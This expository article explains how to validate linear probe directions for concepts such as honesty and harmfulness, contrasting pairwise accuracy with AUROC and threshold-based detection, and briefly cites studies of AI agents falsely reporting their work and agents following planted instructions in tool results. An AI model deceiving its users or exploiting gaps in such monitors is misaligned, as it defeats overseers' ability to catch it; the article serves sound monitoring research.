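# Validating a Probe Direction on Held-Out Contrast Pairs: What Pairwise Accuracy Shows and What It Does Not

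## Probe directions, contrast pairs and the held-out test

A probe direction is a vector that researchers use to read a concept, such as honesty or harmfulness, from a language model's internal state. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, typically several thousand numbers long. This list is the token's activation at that layer, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The activation at the last token of a sentence can carry information about anything earlier in the text, such as its language, its topic, and perhaps whether it is true.

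To read off one concept, a researcher chooses a vector w with as many entries as the activation x and takes the dot product of the two:

s(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

The result is one number per input, called the score, and researchers interpret a higher score as a stronger presence of the concept. For example, with w = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) has a score of 2.0 and (−1, 1) has a score of 0.2.

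Much of the interest in probes comes from AI safety. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* gives a reason to look at activations, which is that a model might produce harmless-looking text while its internal reasoning is misaligned. A dot product also takes so little compute that an operator could calculate one for every token a model writes. This kind of monitoring works only if w tracks the concept it is named after.

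The usual first check uses contrast pairs, each made of two inputs that differ in the concept and match as closely as possible in everything else. The researcher finds w using some of the pairs and holds out the rest. Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the positive member scores higher than the negative one, and random guessing would give about 50%.

### Fitting a direction

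Most of the directions discussed here come from three methods. Each starts from activations at one layer and one token position, written x⁺ for the positive member of a pair and x⁻ for the negative.

Difference in means is the simplest way to find a probe direction. The researcher subtracts the mean of the negative activations from the mean of the positive ones: w = mean(x⁺) − mean(x⁻). If every pair is complete, w equals the average of the differences x⁺ − x⁻, so anything the two members of a pair share cancels out.

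The second method works on the pair differences themselves. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) subtract one member's activation from the other's, normalise each difference, and take as their direction the first principal component, which is the axis along which the differences spread out most. Principal component analysis measures spread around the average, so if every difference runs from the negative member to the positive one, the part they all share is subtracted out with the average. For concepts such as honesty, they therefore flip the sign of every other difference, which turns the shared part into two opposite clusters with a long axis between them. Both w and −w describe that axis equally well, so someone has to look at labelled examples to decide which end is the honest one. The method generally uses 5 to 128 pairs, far fewer than the activation has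 dimensions, and Zou and colleagues warn that an unlucky sample sometimes yields a superficial feature of the texts instead of the concept.

Logistic regression fits w and a constant b so that 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)) is close to 1 for positives and close to 0 for negatives. The learned w is the direction. The constant b doesn't affect which member of a pair scores higher, because it adds the same amount to both scores. This method treats every activation as a separate example and ignores which activations are paired, but it can put less weight on coordinates that vary widely for reasons unrelated to the label.

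The choice of method does not always matter much. *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, a reply to a popular account of the 2023 paper, predicts that an ordinary trained classifier would read a model about as well, though it might need more data. But the methods sometimes give different results. *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a detector modelled on the one from 2023. Because the original detector also responded to stories, the author added training pairs that matched each lie with a passage of fiction labelled as honest. Neither the principal component nor the difference in means could then separate requests for lies from requests for facts, but logistic regression could. The author guesses that fiction and lies differ so much in vocabulary that this difference dominated the directions found by the first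 two methods.

### Making contrast pairs

"Match in everything else" covers some quite different constructions. One keeps the text and changes the instruction before it:

- *Pretend you're an honest person making statements about geography. Paris is the capital of France.*
- *Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about geography. Paris is the capital of France.*

The researcher reads the activations over the sentence about Paris, which is the same in both members of the pair, so any difference in score must come from the instruction. Because the sentence is also true in both, the label records what someone told the model to be, not whether the sentence is true.

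Another construction drops the instruction and changes the statement:

- *The city of Oslo is in Norway.*
- *The city of Oslo is in Peru.*

Here the label is a fact about the world, and nobody asks the model to deceive anyone. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method for finding a truth direction without labels, uses a similar design that pairs each question with two opposite answers.

Neither design suits a concept like harmfulness very well. For that, a researcher can write two requests on the same topic with different aims:

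- *How does a locksmith open a door when the owner has lost the key?*
- *How do I open my neighbour's door while she is away?*

Pairs of this kind match least closely, since the wording and often the length change along with the aim. If the researcher reads activations from the model's answer, the label may also be wrong, because it describes what the prompt requested and the model may not comply. *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?* paired prompts such as "Tell me a fact about the Eiffel Tower" and "Tell me a lie about the Eiffel Tower". One of the lie prompts asked for a fabrication about Shakespeare's works, but Mistral-7B answered that many people regard Shakespeare as one of the greatest writers in English. A researcher who takes labels from the prompts would count that answer as a lie, and would count it as an error if the detector scored it as honest.

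Pairs can also fail to represent their intended concept at all. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) reports a check in which 31 crowd workers supplied 540 usable ratings of pairs for 17 concepts. Fourteen of the concepts validated at 76% or above, but only 66% of individual pairs were clean. Moral valence did worst, with fewer than one in ten pairs clean. Its negatives should have had no moral content, but they expressed the opposite moral pole. A probe separates such pairs perfectly, so someone has to read the pairs to find a fault that the accuracy figure doesn't show.

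### The held-out test, step by step

The researcher first splits the pairs, keeping both members of a pair on the same side of the split. Zou and colleagues fitted directions for probability and risk on 50 pairs, used another 25 to choose the layer, and kept separate pairs for the test. The researcher must also fix the sign of w, using pairs that are not counted in the final test, and then leave w unchanged.

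What remains is arithmetic. The researcher computes the score of both members of each held-out pair and gives a credit of 1 if the positive member scores higher, 0 if it scores lower and ½ if the scores are equal. The pairwise accuracy is the average credit. Five invented pairs show the count at work:

| Pair | Score of positive member | Score of negative member | Difference | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
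| 1 | 4.1 | 2.6 | +1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | +0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −1.9 | +1.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | ½ |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 0 |

The credits add up to 3.5, so the pairwise accuracy is 3.5/5 = 0.70. Only the sign of each difference counts. Pair 1 would earn the same credit if its members scored 0.01 apart in the same order, and it doesn't matter that both members of pair 3 score below zero.

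Ties get half credit, so a direction that gave every input the same score would get 0.5, the score expected from chance. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a paper about checking whether retrieved documents suffice to answer a question, defines pairwise accuracy in the same way. Exact ties should be rare with real activations. If there are many, the most likely cause is a mistake in the token position, since a model that reads from left to right computes identical activations for both members of a pair until their texts diverge.

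Multiplying w by −1 reverses the sign of every difference in the table and turns the accuracy of 0.70 into 0.30. Researchers therefore have to fix the sign of w before looking at the held-out pairs, because choosing it afterward would always let them report at least 0.5, even for a random direction.

The name of the measure is not standard either. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) uses "pair accuracy" for the share of pairs in which a classifier labels *both* members correctly. Computing this for the ten scores above requires a threshold, the score beyond which an input counts as positive. With a threshold of 1.0, only pair 2 has both members on the correct side, so the accuracy is 20% by this definition, compared with 70% by the other.

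### The honesty direction of 2023

Zou and colleagues built their honesty direction from pairs of the first kind, which put the same text under opposite instructions. They took true statements from a dataset by Azaria and Mitchell and paired each with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a dishonest person. They collected activations at successive tokens of each statement because they reasoned that a model has to engage in honesty or dishonesty with every token it produces. They used the first principal component of the differences in activations between the two conditions as the honesty direction.

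On held-out examples, this direction distinguished instructed honesty from instructed dishonesty with over 90% accuracy. Zou and colleagues call this strong in-distribution generalization, meaning that the held-out examples came from the same set-up as the examples used to find the direction, with the same instructions. Those instructions differ in little more than one word, so a direction that tracked only which of the two words was in the prompt would also have passed the test. The result does rule out that the direction had merely fitted noise in its training examples, which is a risk with so few examples and so many dimensions. Zou and colleagues looked for evidence beyond the instructed case by using scenarios in which the model has a motive to lie but no instruction to do so.

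It is unclear whether the "over 90%" figure for honesty is a pairwise accuracy. Zou and colleagues write of classification accuracy on held-out examples, which would normally mean classifying one example at a time. That would require a threshold, and the passage with the figure mentions none. Their general account of scoring in the appendix bases predictions on a list of scores but gives no rule for turning the scores into predictions. For probability and risk, they say that the prediction is the higher-scoring example in each test pair, so those accuracies (92.6% for probability and 90.7% for risk) are pairwise. The honesty figure may well come from the same rule, but anyone citing it as a pairwise accuracy should first confirm this in the released code.

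The question matters because the two ways of counting can give different results for the same scores. In the five invented pairs, pairwise accuracy is 70%, but no threshold classifies more than six of the ten inputs correctly. The negative member of pair 1 scores 2.6, higher than the positive members of all four other pairs.

### Five claims that people rest on the figure

A figure like "over 90% on held-out pairs" turns up in support of at least five claims, which need different evidence.

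1. The direction orders the pairs. The count measures this directly, for pairs of the same make as the held-out ones.

2. The direction classifies single inputs. A monitor in use receives one message, without a partner to compare it with, and so it needs a threshold that works across topics and sources. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) describes a direction that separated answerable from unanswerable questions on several datasets, while the best threshold moved from one dataset to the next. Resetting the threshold for each dataset, with the direction untouched, improved the results by 2.7 to 23.7%. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, whose training data include honest and deceptive instructions after the 2023 model, reports figures that bear on this claim: the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly drawn positive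 outscores a randomly drawn negative, and the detection rate at a threshold that 1% of unrelated chat data exceeds.

3. The scores work as probabilities. To read a score as "90% likely to be dishonest", one needs to know that about nine in ten inputs with that score are dishonest. The order of the pairs cannot establish this. If a researcher doubles w, every score doubles and every pair keeps its order.

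4. The direction tracks the intended concept. The detector in *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?* was good at telling requested facts from requested lies, and it also fired at correct Python code. Its author suspects that it responds whenever the model does something other than recall facts.

5. The model uses the direction. An activation can contain a readable trace of honesty that has no part in producing the answer. Zou and colleagues themselves class reading accuracy as evidence of correlation, and look to experiments that add, remove or restore the activity for anything stronger.

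These claims do not form a sequence in which each depends on the one before. If the harmful requests in a dataset are longer than the harmless ones, a direction that tracks length can order the pairs correctly, classify single requests and even support well-calibrated probabilities on that dataset, even though it has nothing to do with harm. Conversely, a vector may influence the model's behavior but be a poor detector, because topic and phrasing affect the score more than the concept does.

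## Pairwise accuracy compared with AUROC

Pairwise accuracy and AUROC both measure how often positive inputs score above negative ones. Pairwise accuracy compares each positive only with its own partner, while AUROC compares it with every negative in the test set. The two figures can differ widely on the same scores, mostly because of the pair offset, the part of the score that both members of a pair share.

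### Definitions

Suppose there are n held-out pairs, and write pᵢ and qᵢ for the scores of the positive and negative members of pair i. Let c(a, b) be the credit (1, ½ or 0, as before) for comparing a positive's score a with a negative's score b. Then:

pairwise accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ c(pᵢ, qᵢ)

AUROC = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ c(pᵢ, qⱼ)

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, defines both measures this way for probes that detect harmful requests, and reports pairwise accuracy of 0.829 to 0.929 and AUROC of 0.701 to 0.860. He points out that AUROC does not use pair membership. Shuffling the negatives among the pairs would leave AUROC unchanged but would usually change pairwise accuracy.

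The five invented pairs from the previous section had a pairwise accuracy of 0.70. Comparing each of their five positives with all five negatives gives 25 comparisons, which earn 14.5 credits, so the AUROC is 0.58. Five of those comparisons are the own-pair ones, with 3.5 credits. The other 20 earn only 11, or 0.55 each on average. The same split works for any set of pairs:

AUROC = (1/n) × pairwise accuracy + (1 − 1/n) × cross-pair accuracy

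Cross-pair accuracy here means the average credit over comparisons where the positive and the negative come from different pairs. With 100 pairs, 1% of the comparisons in the AUROC are between members of the same pair, and pairwise accuracy does not use the other 99%.

### Why the pair offset disappears

Add a constant bᵢ to both scores of pair i. The difference within the pair doesn't change:

(pᵢ + bᵢ) − (qᵢ + bᵢ) = pᵢ − qᵢ

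Each pair can have a different constant, of any size, and pairwise accuracy will still be the same. For two members of different pairs, however, the difference becomes

(pᵢ + bᵢ) − (qⱼ + bⱼ) = (pᵢ − qⱼ) + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

and a large enough gap between bᵢ and bⱼ reverses the order. Shifting the five invented pairs around shows how much this matters:

| What happens to the five pairs | Pairwise accuracy | AUROC |
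|---|---|---|
| Scores as given | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Each pair shifted so that its two scores average zero | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Pairs shifted by 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Pairwise accuracy therefore carries no information about pair offsets, so a value of 0.70 is not enough to identify which row of the table applies.

In a real test, the offsets come from whatever the two texts in a pair have in common. Suppose a harmfulness direction gives 6 to a request for help with a burglary and 5 to an innocent question about locks, then 2 to a request for help poisoning a cake and 1 to an innocent question about baking. Both pairs are in the right order, but the question about locks scores well above the poisoning request because the direction responds more strongly to locks than to harm.

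A difference-in-means direction can also have this problem. Anything the members of a pair share cancels out when the researcher computes w, so the topic doesn't contribute to w. But this doesn't make w perpendicular to the activations that represent topics, so the dot product can still include a large topic effect from each new input.

### How far apart the two figures can be

Suppose that the direction orders all n pairs correctly, so pᵢ > qᵢ for every i. How low can the AUROC be?

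Take any two pairs, i and j. There are two cross-pair comparisons between them: pᵢ with qⱼ, and pⱼ with qᵢ. At least one must come out right. If the first one fails, then pᵢ ≤ qⱼ, and so

pⱼ > qⱼ ≥ pᵢ > qᵢ

which means that the second one succeeds. There are n(n − 1)/2 ways to choose two pairs, and each contributes at least one credit. The n own-pair comparisons contribute n more. The total is at least n(n + 1)/2 credits out of n², so

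AUROC ≥ (n + 1)/(2n)

For 100 pairs, this guarantees an AUROC of only 0.505, barely more than chance. No better guarantee is possible, because some scores reach the bound exactly. For example, if the positive member of pair i scores i + 0.5 and the negative member scores i, for i from 1 to 100, every positive scores higher than its partner and pairwise accuracy is 100%. But the positive of pair i scores higher than only the negatives of pairs 1 to i, which gives 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 successes in 10,000 comparisons, or an AUROC of 0.505. AUROC is this low because the concept adds only half a point to the score, while differences between pairs shift it by up to 99 points.

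AUROC can also be higher than pairwise accuracy. Suppose three pairs have scores (10, 0), (10, 0) and (4, 5), with the positive member first. The direction orders two of the three pairs correctly, so pairwise accuracy is 2/3. AUROC compares each positive with each negative, and eight of these nine comparisons are correct, so it is 8/9. Both scores in the third pair lie between the other pairs' negatives and positives, so misordering them barely affects the overall ranking.

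The argument for the bound also covers directions that get some pairs wrong. If there are no ties and r pairs are in the right order, those pairs alone guarantee r(r + 1)/2 credits. The m pairs in the wrong order cost at least m(m + 1)/2 by the same reasoning in reverse. Hence

r(r + 1)/(2n²) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − m(m + 1)/(2n²)

With 90 of 100 pairs in the right order, the AUROC can be as low as 0.41 or as high as 0.99. These extremes require quite contrived scores. To get 0.41, for instance, the ten wrongly ordered pairs must have the ten lowest positives and the ten highest negatives in the set. A model with more ordinary scores gives a better idea of the gap to expect.

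### A Gaussian model

Assume that each score is the sum of three parts:

score = u ± δ/2 + ε

Both members of a pair share the pair offset u, which varies between pairs with standard deviation τ. The concept adds δ/2 to the positive member and subtracts δ/2 from the negative one. The noise ε is drawn separately for each input and has standard deviation σ. Both u and ε are normally distributed, and all draws are independent. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977.

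Within a pair the offset cancels, leaving a difference of δ plus two noise terms. This difference has mean δ and variance 2σ², so the chance that it is positive is

pairwise accuracy = Φ(δ / (√2 σ))

Between pairs the two offsets remain. The difference still has mean δ, but its variance is now 2σ² + 2τ²:

AUROC = Φ(δ / √(2(σ² + τ²)))

The second formula describes cross-pair comparisons, which are practically the whole of the AUROC unless there are very few pairs.

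A third quantity is useful for comparison. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the positives that score above a threshold and the negatives that score at or below it. Positives and negatives have the same spread in this model, so the best threshold is halfway between their means. Each mean is δ/2 from that point, and single scores have standard deviation √(σ² + τ²), so

best balanced accuracy = Φ(δ / (2√(σ² + τ²)))

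Now let δ = 2 and σ = 0.5, and vary only the spread of the offsets:

| Offset spread τ | Pairwise accuracy | AUROC | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.977 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.897 | 0.814 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.629 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.556 | 0.540 |

At τ = 3, the direction orders nearly every pair correctly, but even the best threshold misclassifies more than a third of single inputs. A researcher could not detect this from the first column alone.

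The AUROC formula is a standard result. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, write it as Φ(SNR/√2), where SNR is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation within a class. In the model above, that standard deviation is √(σ² + τ²), so pair offsets count as noise. They found that scores within each class were largely normal on language model activations, and that most measured AUROCs lay on or near the predicted curve. This supports using the formula for real probes, although their evidence comes from single inputs and does not show how the variance is split between u and ε.

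A researcher who has the scores can estimate that division by correlating pᵢ with qᵢ across the pairs. In the model, the correlation is

ρ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

and pairwise accuracy is Φ(z/√(1 − ρ)), where z is the value for which Φ(z) equals the AUROC. If the AUROC is 0.80 and the correlation is 0.5, pairwise accuracy comes to 0.88. At τ = 3 in the table, the correlation is 0.97.

In the model, pairwise accuracy is at least as high as AUROC whenever δ is positive. The model assumes that δ is the same for every pair, which is not true of the three pairs with AUROC 8/9, whose differences are 10, 10 and −1. If δ varies between pairs with standard deviation γ, independently of the offset, then AUROC is higher once γ exceeds 2τ. This could happen with a direction that responds very strongly to some examples of a concept and hardly at all to others. Pairs on varied topics are more likely to have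 large offsets, in which case pairwise accuracy will be higher than AUROC.

### The forced-choice theorem

Pairwise accuracy and AUROC are sometimes treated as the same number. The basis for this is a theorem from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer can tell a signal from background noise. In a two-alternative forced-choice experiment, the observer receives one stimulus with noise alone and another with a signal added, and has to say which one contains the signal. Green and Swets showed that the share of correct choices equals the area under the observer's receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC).

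The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Assuming for now that there are no ties, as the threshold falls from above every score, the curve goes up one step each time the threshold passes a positive and right one step each time it passes a negative. The curve's height at each step to the right is the share of positives that score above that negative. The area under the curve is therefore the average of this share over all negatives, which is the double sum in the definition of AUROC. The area is also the chance of a correct choice if the experimenter draws one positive and one negative independently and the observer picks the one with the higher score, because every combination is equally likely.

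*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) brought this result to medical imaging. In the usual radiology study, a reader sees the scans of healthy and ill patients in random order and rates each one separately, rather than comparing two side by side. Hanley and McNeil explain that calculating the area from such ratings amounts to forming random pairs of scans and checking which one the reader rated as more suspicious. In their example, one reader rated 51 abnormal and 58 normal CT scans on a five-point scale. These give 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal scan, and the credits add up to 2,642, for an area of 0.893.

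They also show that the same number is the Wilcoxon statistic, an older measure of whether values in one group tend to exceed values in another, which gives half credit for ties. Ties are common on a five-point scale, and fitting a smooth curve to the same ratings gives a somewhat larger area of 0.911. Probe scores are nearly continuous, so this discrepancy hardly matters for them. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the two score distributions, so it works as well for skewed or lumpy scores as for normal ones.

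The theorem requires the two items to be independent, and the members of a contrast pair are not. The researcher built them to share a topic and wording, so they also share an offset. The test includes only n of the n² possible combinations of a positive and a negative, and in those n the offset cancels. If the negatives were shuffled at random before counting, the theorem would apply, and the share of correctly ordered pairs, averaged over all possible shuffles, would equal the AUROC. For the five invented pairs, that average is 0.58.

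The theorem also explains why some papers call AUROC "pairwise accuracy". In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers, on the assumption that weaker papers should attract more comments. They selected 30 strong and 30 weak papers for each measure of quality, such as citations or reviewers' scores. Their "pairwise accuracy" is the percentage of weak–strong combinations in which the weak paper received more comments, with half credit for ties. They did not match the papers by subject or length, so this is an AUROC with the number of comments as the score. The best system reached 0.83. Readers can tell which measure a paper reports from the number of comparisons. With 30 positives and 30 negatives, pairwise accuracy in the sense used here has 30 comparisons and AUROC has 900.

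### Matched studies in medicine

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they test whether a measurement predicts a disease. In a matched case-control study, they pair each patient with a healthy person who matches on factors such as age and sex. Some then ignore the matching when they compute the AUROC. Brentnall, Cuzick and colleagues (2014), in *A concordance index for matched case-control studies with applications in cancer risk*, argue against this and propose a matched concordance index. This index is the probability that the measurement is higher in a patient than in a healthy person with the same values of the matching factors. For one-to-one matching, their estimate of the index is the pairwise accuracy, with half credit for ties.

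They also derive the matched index for Gaussian noise. If the noise within each group has standard deviation 1 and patients are shifted by δ from healthy people, the index is Φ(δ/√2), which agrees with the formula above when σ = 1. In a constructed example, a biological marker's values barely overlap between young and old people. The matched index is 0.64 and the unmatched AUROC is 0.57, although the marker separates patients from healthy people equally well in both age groups.

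Real data show similar gaps. Dense breast tissue is a strong risk factor for breast cancer, but density falls with age while cancer risk rises. Brentnall and colleagues analyzed 72 women with cancer and 486 without, from a trial that had balanced the two groups by age. Density had an AUROC of 0.54 when they ignored age and a matched index of 0.60. Density was predictive according to both the matched index and a standard regression for matched data, but the confidence interval for the unmatched AUROC included 0.5.

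In their lung cancer example, researchers in Liverpool matched 579 patients to two controls each by age and sex, and developed a risk score from smoking and four other factors. The unmatched AUROC was about 0.7 and the matched index was 0.80. Two other datasets without age matching gave AUROCs closer to 0.8. The AUROC of 0.7 is probably low partly because the score rises with age. In the general population, this helps the score separate patients from controls, because lung cancer patients tend to be older. When patients and controls are matched by age, the age effect can only make them harder to tell apart.

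An AUROC computed from contrast pairs also doesn't estimate the AUROC a probe will have in use. Brentnall and colleagues say that an unmatched figure from matched data lacks interpretation because it doesn't describe the population of interest. In a set of contrast pairs, every topic has as many positives as negatives, which is rarely true of the messages a monitor receives. In the Gaussian model with τ = 3, the AUROC was 0.679. It rises to 0.88 if harmful messages in real traffic come from topics whose offsets are 3 points higher on average, and drops to 0.41, which is worse than chance, if they come from topics whose offsets are 3 points lower. The contrast pairs and the pairwise accuracy are the same in both cases.

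A probe with high pairwise accuracy but low AUROC can still be useful for building a detector. Brentnall and colleagues note that if the matched index is 1, the measurement and the matching factors together separate the groups perfectly. Similarly, a detector could estimate the offset in a probe's score and subtract it. In the Gaussian model with τ = 3, a monitor that subtracted each message's exact offset would have a balanced accuracy of 0.977 instead of 0.629. Real offsets are unknown, and a topic label would probably recover only part of them.

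Two details from the medical work apply directly to probes. When there are several negatives for one positive, Brentnall and colleagues average the credits within the group before averaging over groups. They also plot each group's credit against the matching factor to check whether the index is constant. For breast density, the index was 0.63 in the oldest women and 0.58 in the youngest. A probe with 90% pairwise accuracy might order every geography pair correctly but do no better than chance on medicine, and plotting credit against topic would show this. A later paper, *Conditional concordance-assisted learning under matched case-control design for combining biomarkers*, builds on conditional concordance to choose how to combine several measurements into one score, a task close to fitting w on contrast pairs.

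### Choosing between answers to the same question

Multiple-choice tests, like contrast pairs, compare scores within an item. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In its MC1 version, each question has one correct answer and several wrong ones. The standard evaluation picks the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. Zou and colleagues instead put each answer into a separate prompt that asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in it, then took the dot product of the activation with a truthfulness direction. They don't say how they used these scores to choose an answer, but since each question has one correct answer, they almost certainly picked the one with the highest score.

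They tried directions from three sources of training examples. They also tested a heuristic, in which the model describes in words how truthful each answer is. These are the percentages of questions that each method got right with three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat:

| Method | 7B model | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluation | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Verbal rating | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
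| Truthfulness direction, first source | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 |
| Truthfulness direction, second source | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 |
| Truthfulness direction, third source | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the models have a consistent internal concept of truthfulness. The gains over the standard evaluation are large for every model size. The gains over the verbal rating are large for 7B and 70B but small for 13B, where one of the three directions does slightly worse than the rating.

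The invariance argument applies to all of these figures. If some questions raise the score of every answer by 50 points, the same answer still scores highest. The 69.8% therefore measures how well the direction picks the true answer from answers to the same question. It doesn't show that true answers to one question score above false answers to another, as a lie detector with a single threshold would require. Comparing answers to the same question also removes only the effects they share, so if one answer is longer than the rest, any effect of length on the score remains.

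The percentages are not directly comparable with pairwise accuracies, because the correct answer has to score higher than all the wrong ones at once. A direction that ranks the correct answer higher in 90% of its comparisons with each of four wrong answers picks the correct one in between 60% of questions, if its failures all fall on different questions, and 90%, if they fall on the same ones. Random guessing among five answers gives 20%. An MC1 score of 69.8% therefore implies an average pairwise accuracy of at least 69.8%, and probably higher.

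For some uses, the comparison within an item is the right measure. For example, an operator might have a model write two answers to each question and show the user the one with the higher truthfulness score. Both answers share the question's offset, so it doesn't affect the choice. If one answer is true and the other false, pairwise accuracy on similar pairs is the probability of showing the true one, and AUROC would understate how well the system works whenever offsets are large. The same applies to picking the best of several drafts. But the method always picks something, and pairwise accuracy does not measure how often all the candidates are false.

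Pairwise comparison can also work for single inputs if the operator can create the missing partner. For a yes/no question, the operator can add "yes" and "no" to the question and compare the scores of the two versions. This usually isn't possible for a message from a stranger, because it has no obvious harmless version to compare with. If the operator wants to rank such messages so that reviewers read the most suspicious ones first, the relevant figure is the AUROC on a sample with the same mix of topics as the real traffic.

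## Choosing a threshold from paired data

A monitor that classifies messages one at a time needs a threshold, and neither AUROC nor pairwise accuracy determines one. Adding 100 to every score changes neither metric but raises the best threshold by 100. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) points out that an operator deploys a score with a threshold, and crossing it may stop an agent or call in a person, while AUROC averages over many thresholds that nobody would use.

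### Why correct order is not enough

A threshold t classifies both members of pair i correctly if it falls in the gap between their scores, so that qᵢ ≤ t < pᵢ. Every pair in the right order has such a gap, but the gaps of different pairs need not overlap. Three of the five invented pairs from the first section are in the right order, with gaps from 2.6 to 4.1, from 0.3 to 1.2 and from −1.9 to −0.8. These gaps do not overlap, so no threshold can classify both members of more than one pair correctly.

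The same idea gives an exact relation between pairs and error rates. For each pair, count +1 if the positive member scores above t and −1 if the negative member does. The total is +1 if t splits the pair the right way, −1 if it splits the pair the wrong way, and 0 if both members are on the same side. Averaging over all pairs gives

TPR − FPR = share of pairs split the right way − share split the wrong way

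where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates at t. A pair with both members on the same side adds nothing, even if its order is correct. If the direction orders every pair correctly, no threshold can split a pair the wrong way, and TPR − FPR is simply the share of pairs whose gap contains t.

### The Gaussian example at a 1% false-positive rate

That share can be very small. In the Gaussian model from the previous section, with δ = 2, σ = 0.5 and τ = 3, the direction orders 99.8% of pairs correctly. Negative scores have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 3²) = 3.04. A normal variable lies more than 2.326 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is

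t = −1 + 2.326 × 3.04 ≈ 6.07

Positive scores have a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation. The threshold is therefore (6.07 − 1)/3.04 = 1.67 standard deviations above their mean, and

TPR = 1 − Φ(1.67) ≈ 0.048

Out of 1,000 pairs, the threshold flags 48 positives and 10 negatives, so it falls between the two scores in only about 38 pairs. The flagged positives come mostly from topics with high offsets.

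The general formula is TPR = Φ(δ/√(σ² + τ²) − 2.326). Applying it to the four offset spreads used earlier gives:

| Offset spread τ | Pairwise accuracy | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.897 | 0.296 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.556 | 0.017 |

Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.897 misses about 70% of positives at this threshold. Real probes can do worse than the formula predicts, because the threshold for a low false-positive rate depends on the highest negative scores, where real distributions may not be normal. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents that sometimes gave users false reports of their work. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. At a 1% false-positive rate, the formula predicts that it would catch 71% of positives, but it caught 18.9%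 (7 of 37). It caught 56.8% at a 2% rate and all of them at 5%. Some of the difference between the predicted and actual results may arise because Zhang and colleagues counted false positives per turn and detections per run.

Gao reports a more extreme case from AgentDojo, a test in which an agent reads tool results that contain planted instructions. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow those instructions. One version had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 positive cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. The two figures again use different units, since the AUROC is for single attempts and the detection figure is for cases of ten attempts each.

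### Four rules and the data they need

Researchers usually set a threshold by one of four rules. In the Gaussian example with τ = 3, they give:

| Rule | Threshold | TPR | FPR | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the class means | 0 | 0.63 | 0.37 | Some positives and negatives |
| Largest TPR − FPR | 0 | 0.63 | 0.37 | Enough of both to trace their distributions |
| 5th percentile of positive scores | −4.0 | 0.95 | 0.84 | Positives only |
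| 1% false-positive rate | 6.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Many negatives |

The midpoint between the class means is the easiest threshold to compute, because a researcher who has a difference-in-means direction already has both means. Averages are also fairly stable even with few examples. The midpoint works well if positives and negatives have similar spreads, but if one class has a long tail, it can be far from the threshold with the fewest errors.

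Maximizing TPR − FPR also minimizes the average of the two error rates, which equals (1 − (TPR − FPR))/2. On contrast pairs, it maximizes the share of pairs that the threshold splits correctly minus the share it splits the wrong way. The chosen threshold can overfit a small sample, so the researcher should choose it on some pairs and measure its errors on others. The rule also treats a one-point rise in missed positives as equally bad as a one-point rise in false positives, which few operators would agree with.

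*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on detecting misuse of Google's Gemini models, instead uses the threshold that minimizes a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights are 5 for missed attacks, 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, and 2 for false positives on hard negatives (harmless inputs that resemble attacks). The negative members of contrast pairs are hard negatives in this sense, so an operator with these weights would accept a threshold that flags many of them if it rarely flagged ordinary traffic.

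Setting the threshold at a percentile of the positive scores directly determines the true-positive rate. If the threshold is the 5th percentile, 95% of the positives used to set it score above it. The rule uses no negatives, so it doesn't limit false positives, and in the Gaussian example it flags 84% of negatives.

Setting a fixed false-positive rate has the opposite weakness, since nothing guarantees that the monitor will catch many positives. The data are easy to find for most concepts, because nearly all ordinary traffic is negative. But the rule takes more examples than a typical set of contrast pairs contains. Suppose an operator uses the highest of m independent negative scores as the threshold. The true false-positive rate exceeds α only if all m scores happened to miss the top share α of the distribution, and the chance of this is (1 − α)^m. To keep that chance below 5%, the operator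 needs

m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

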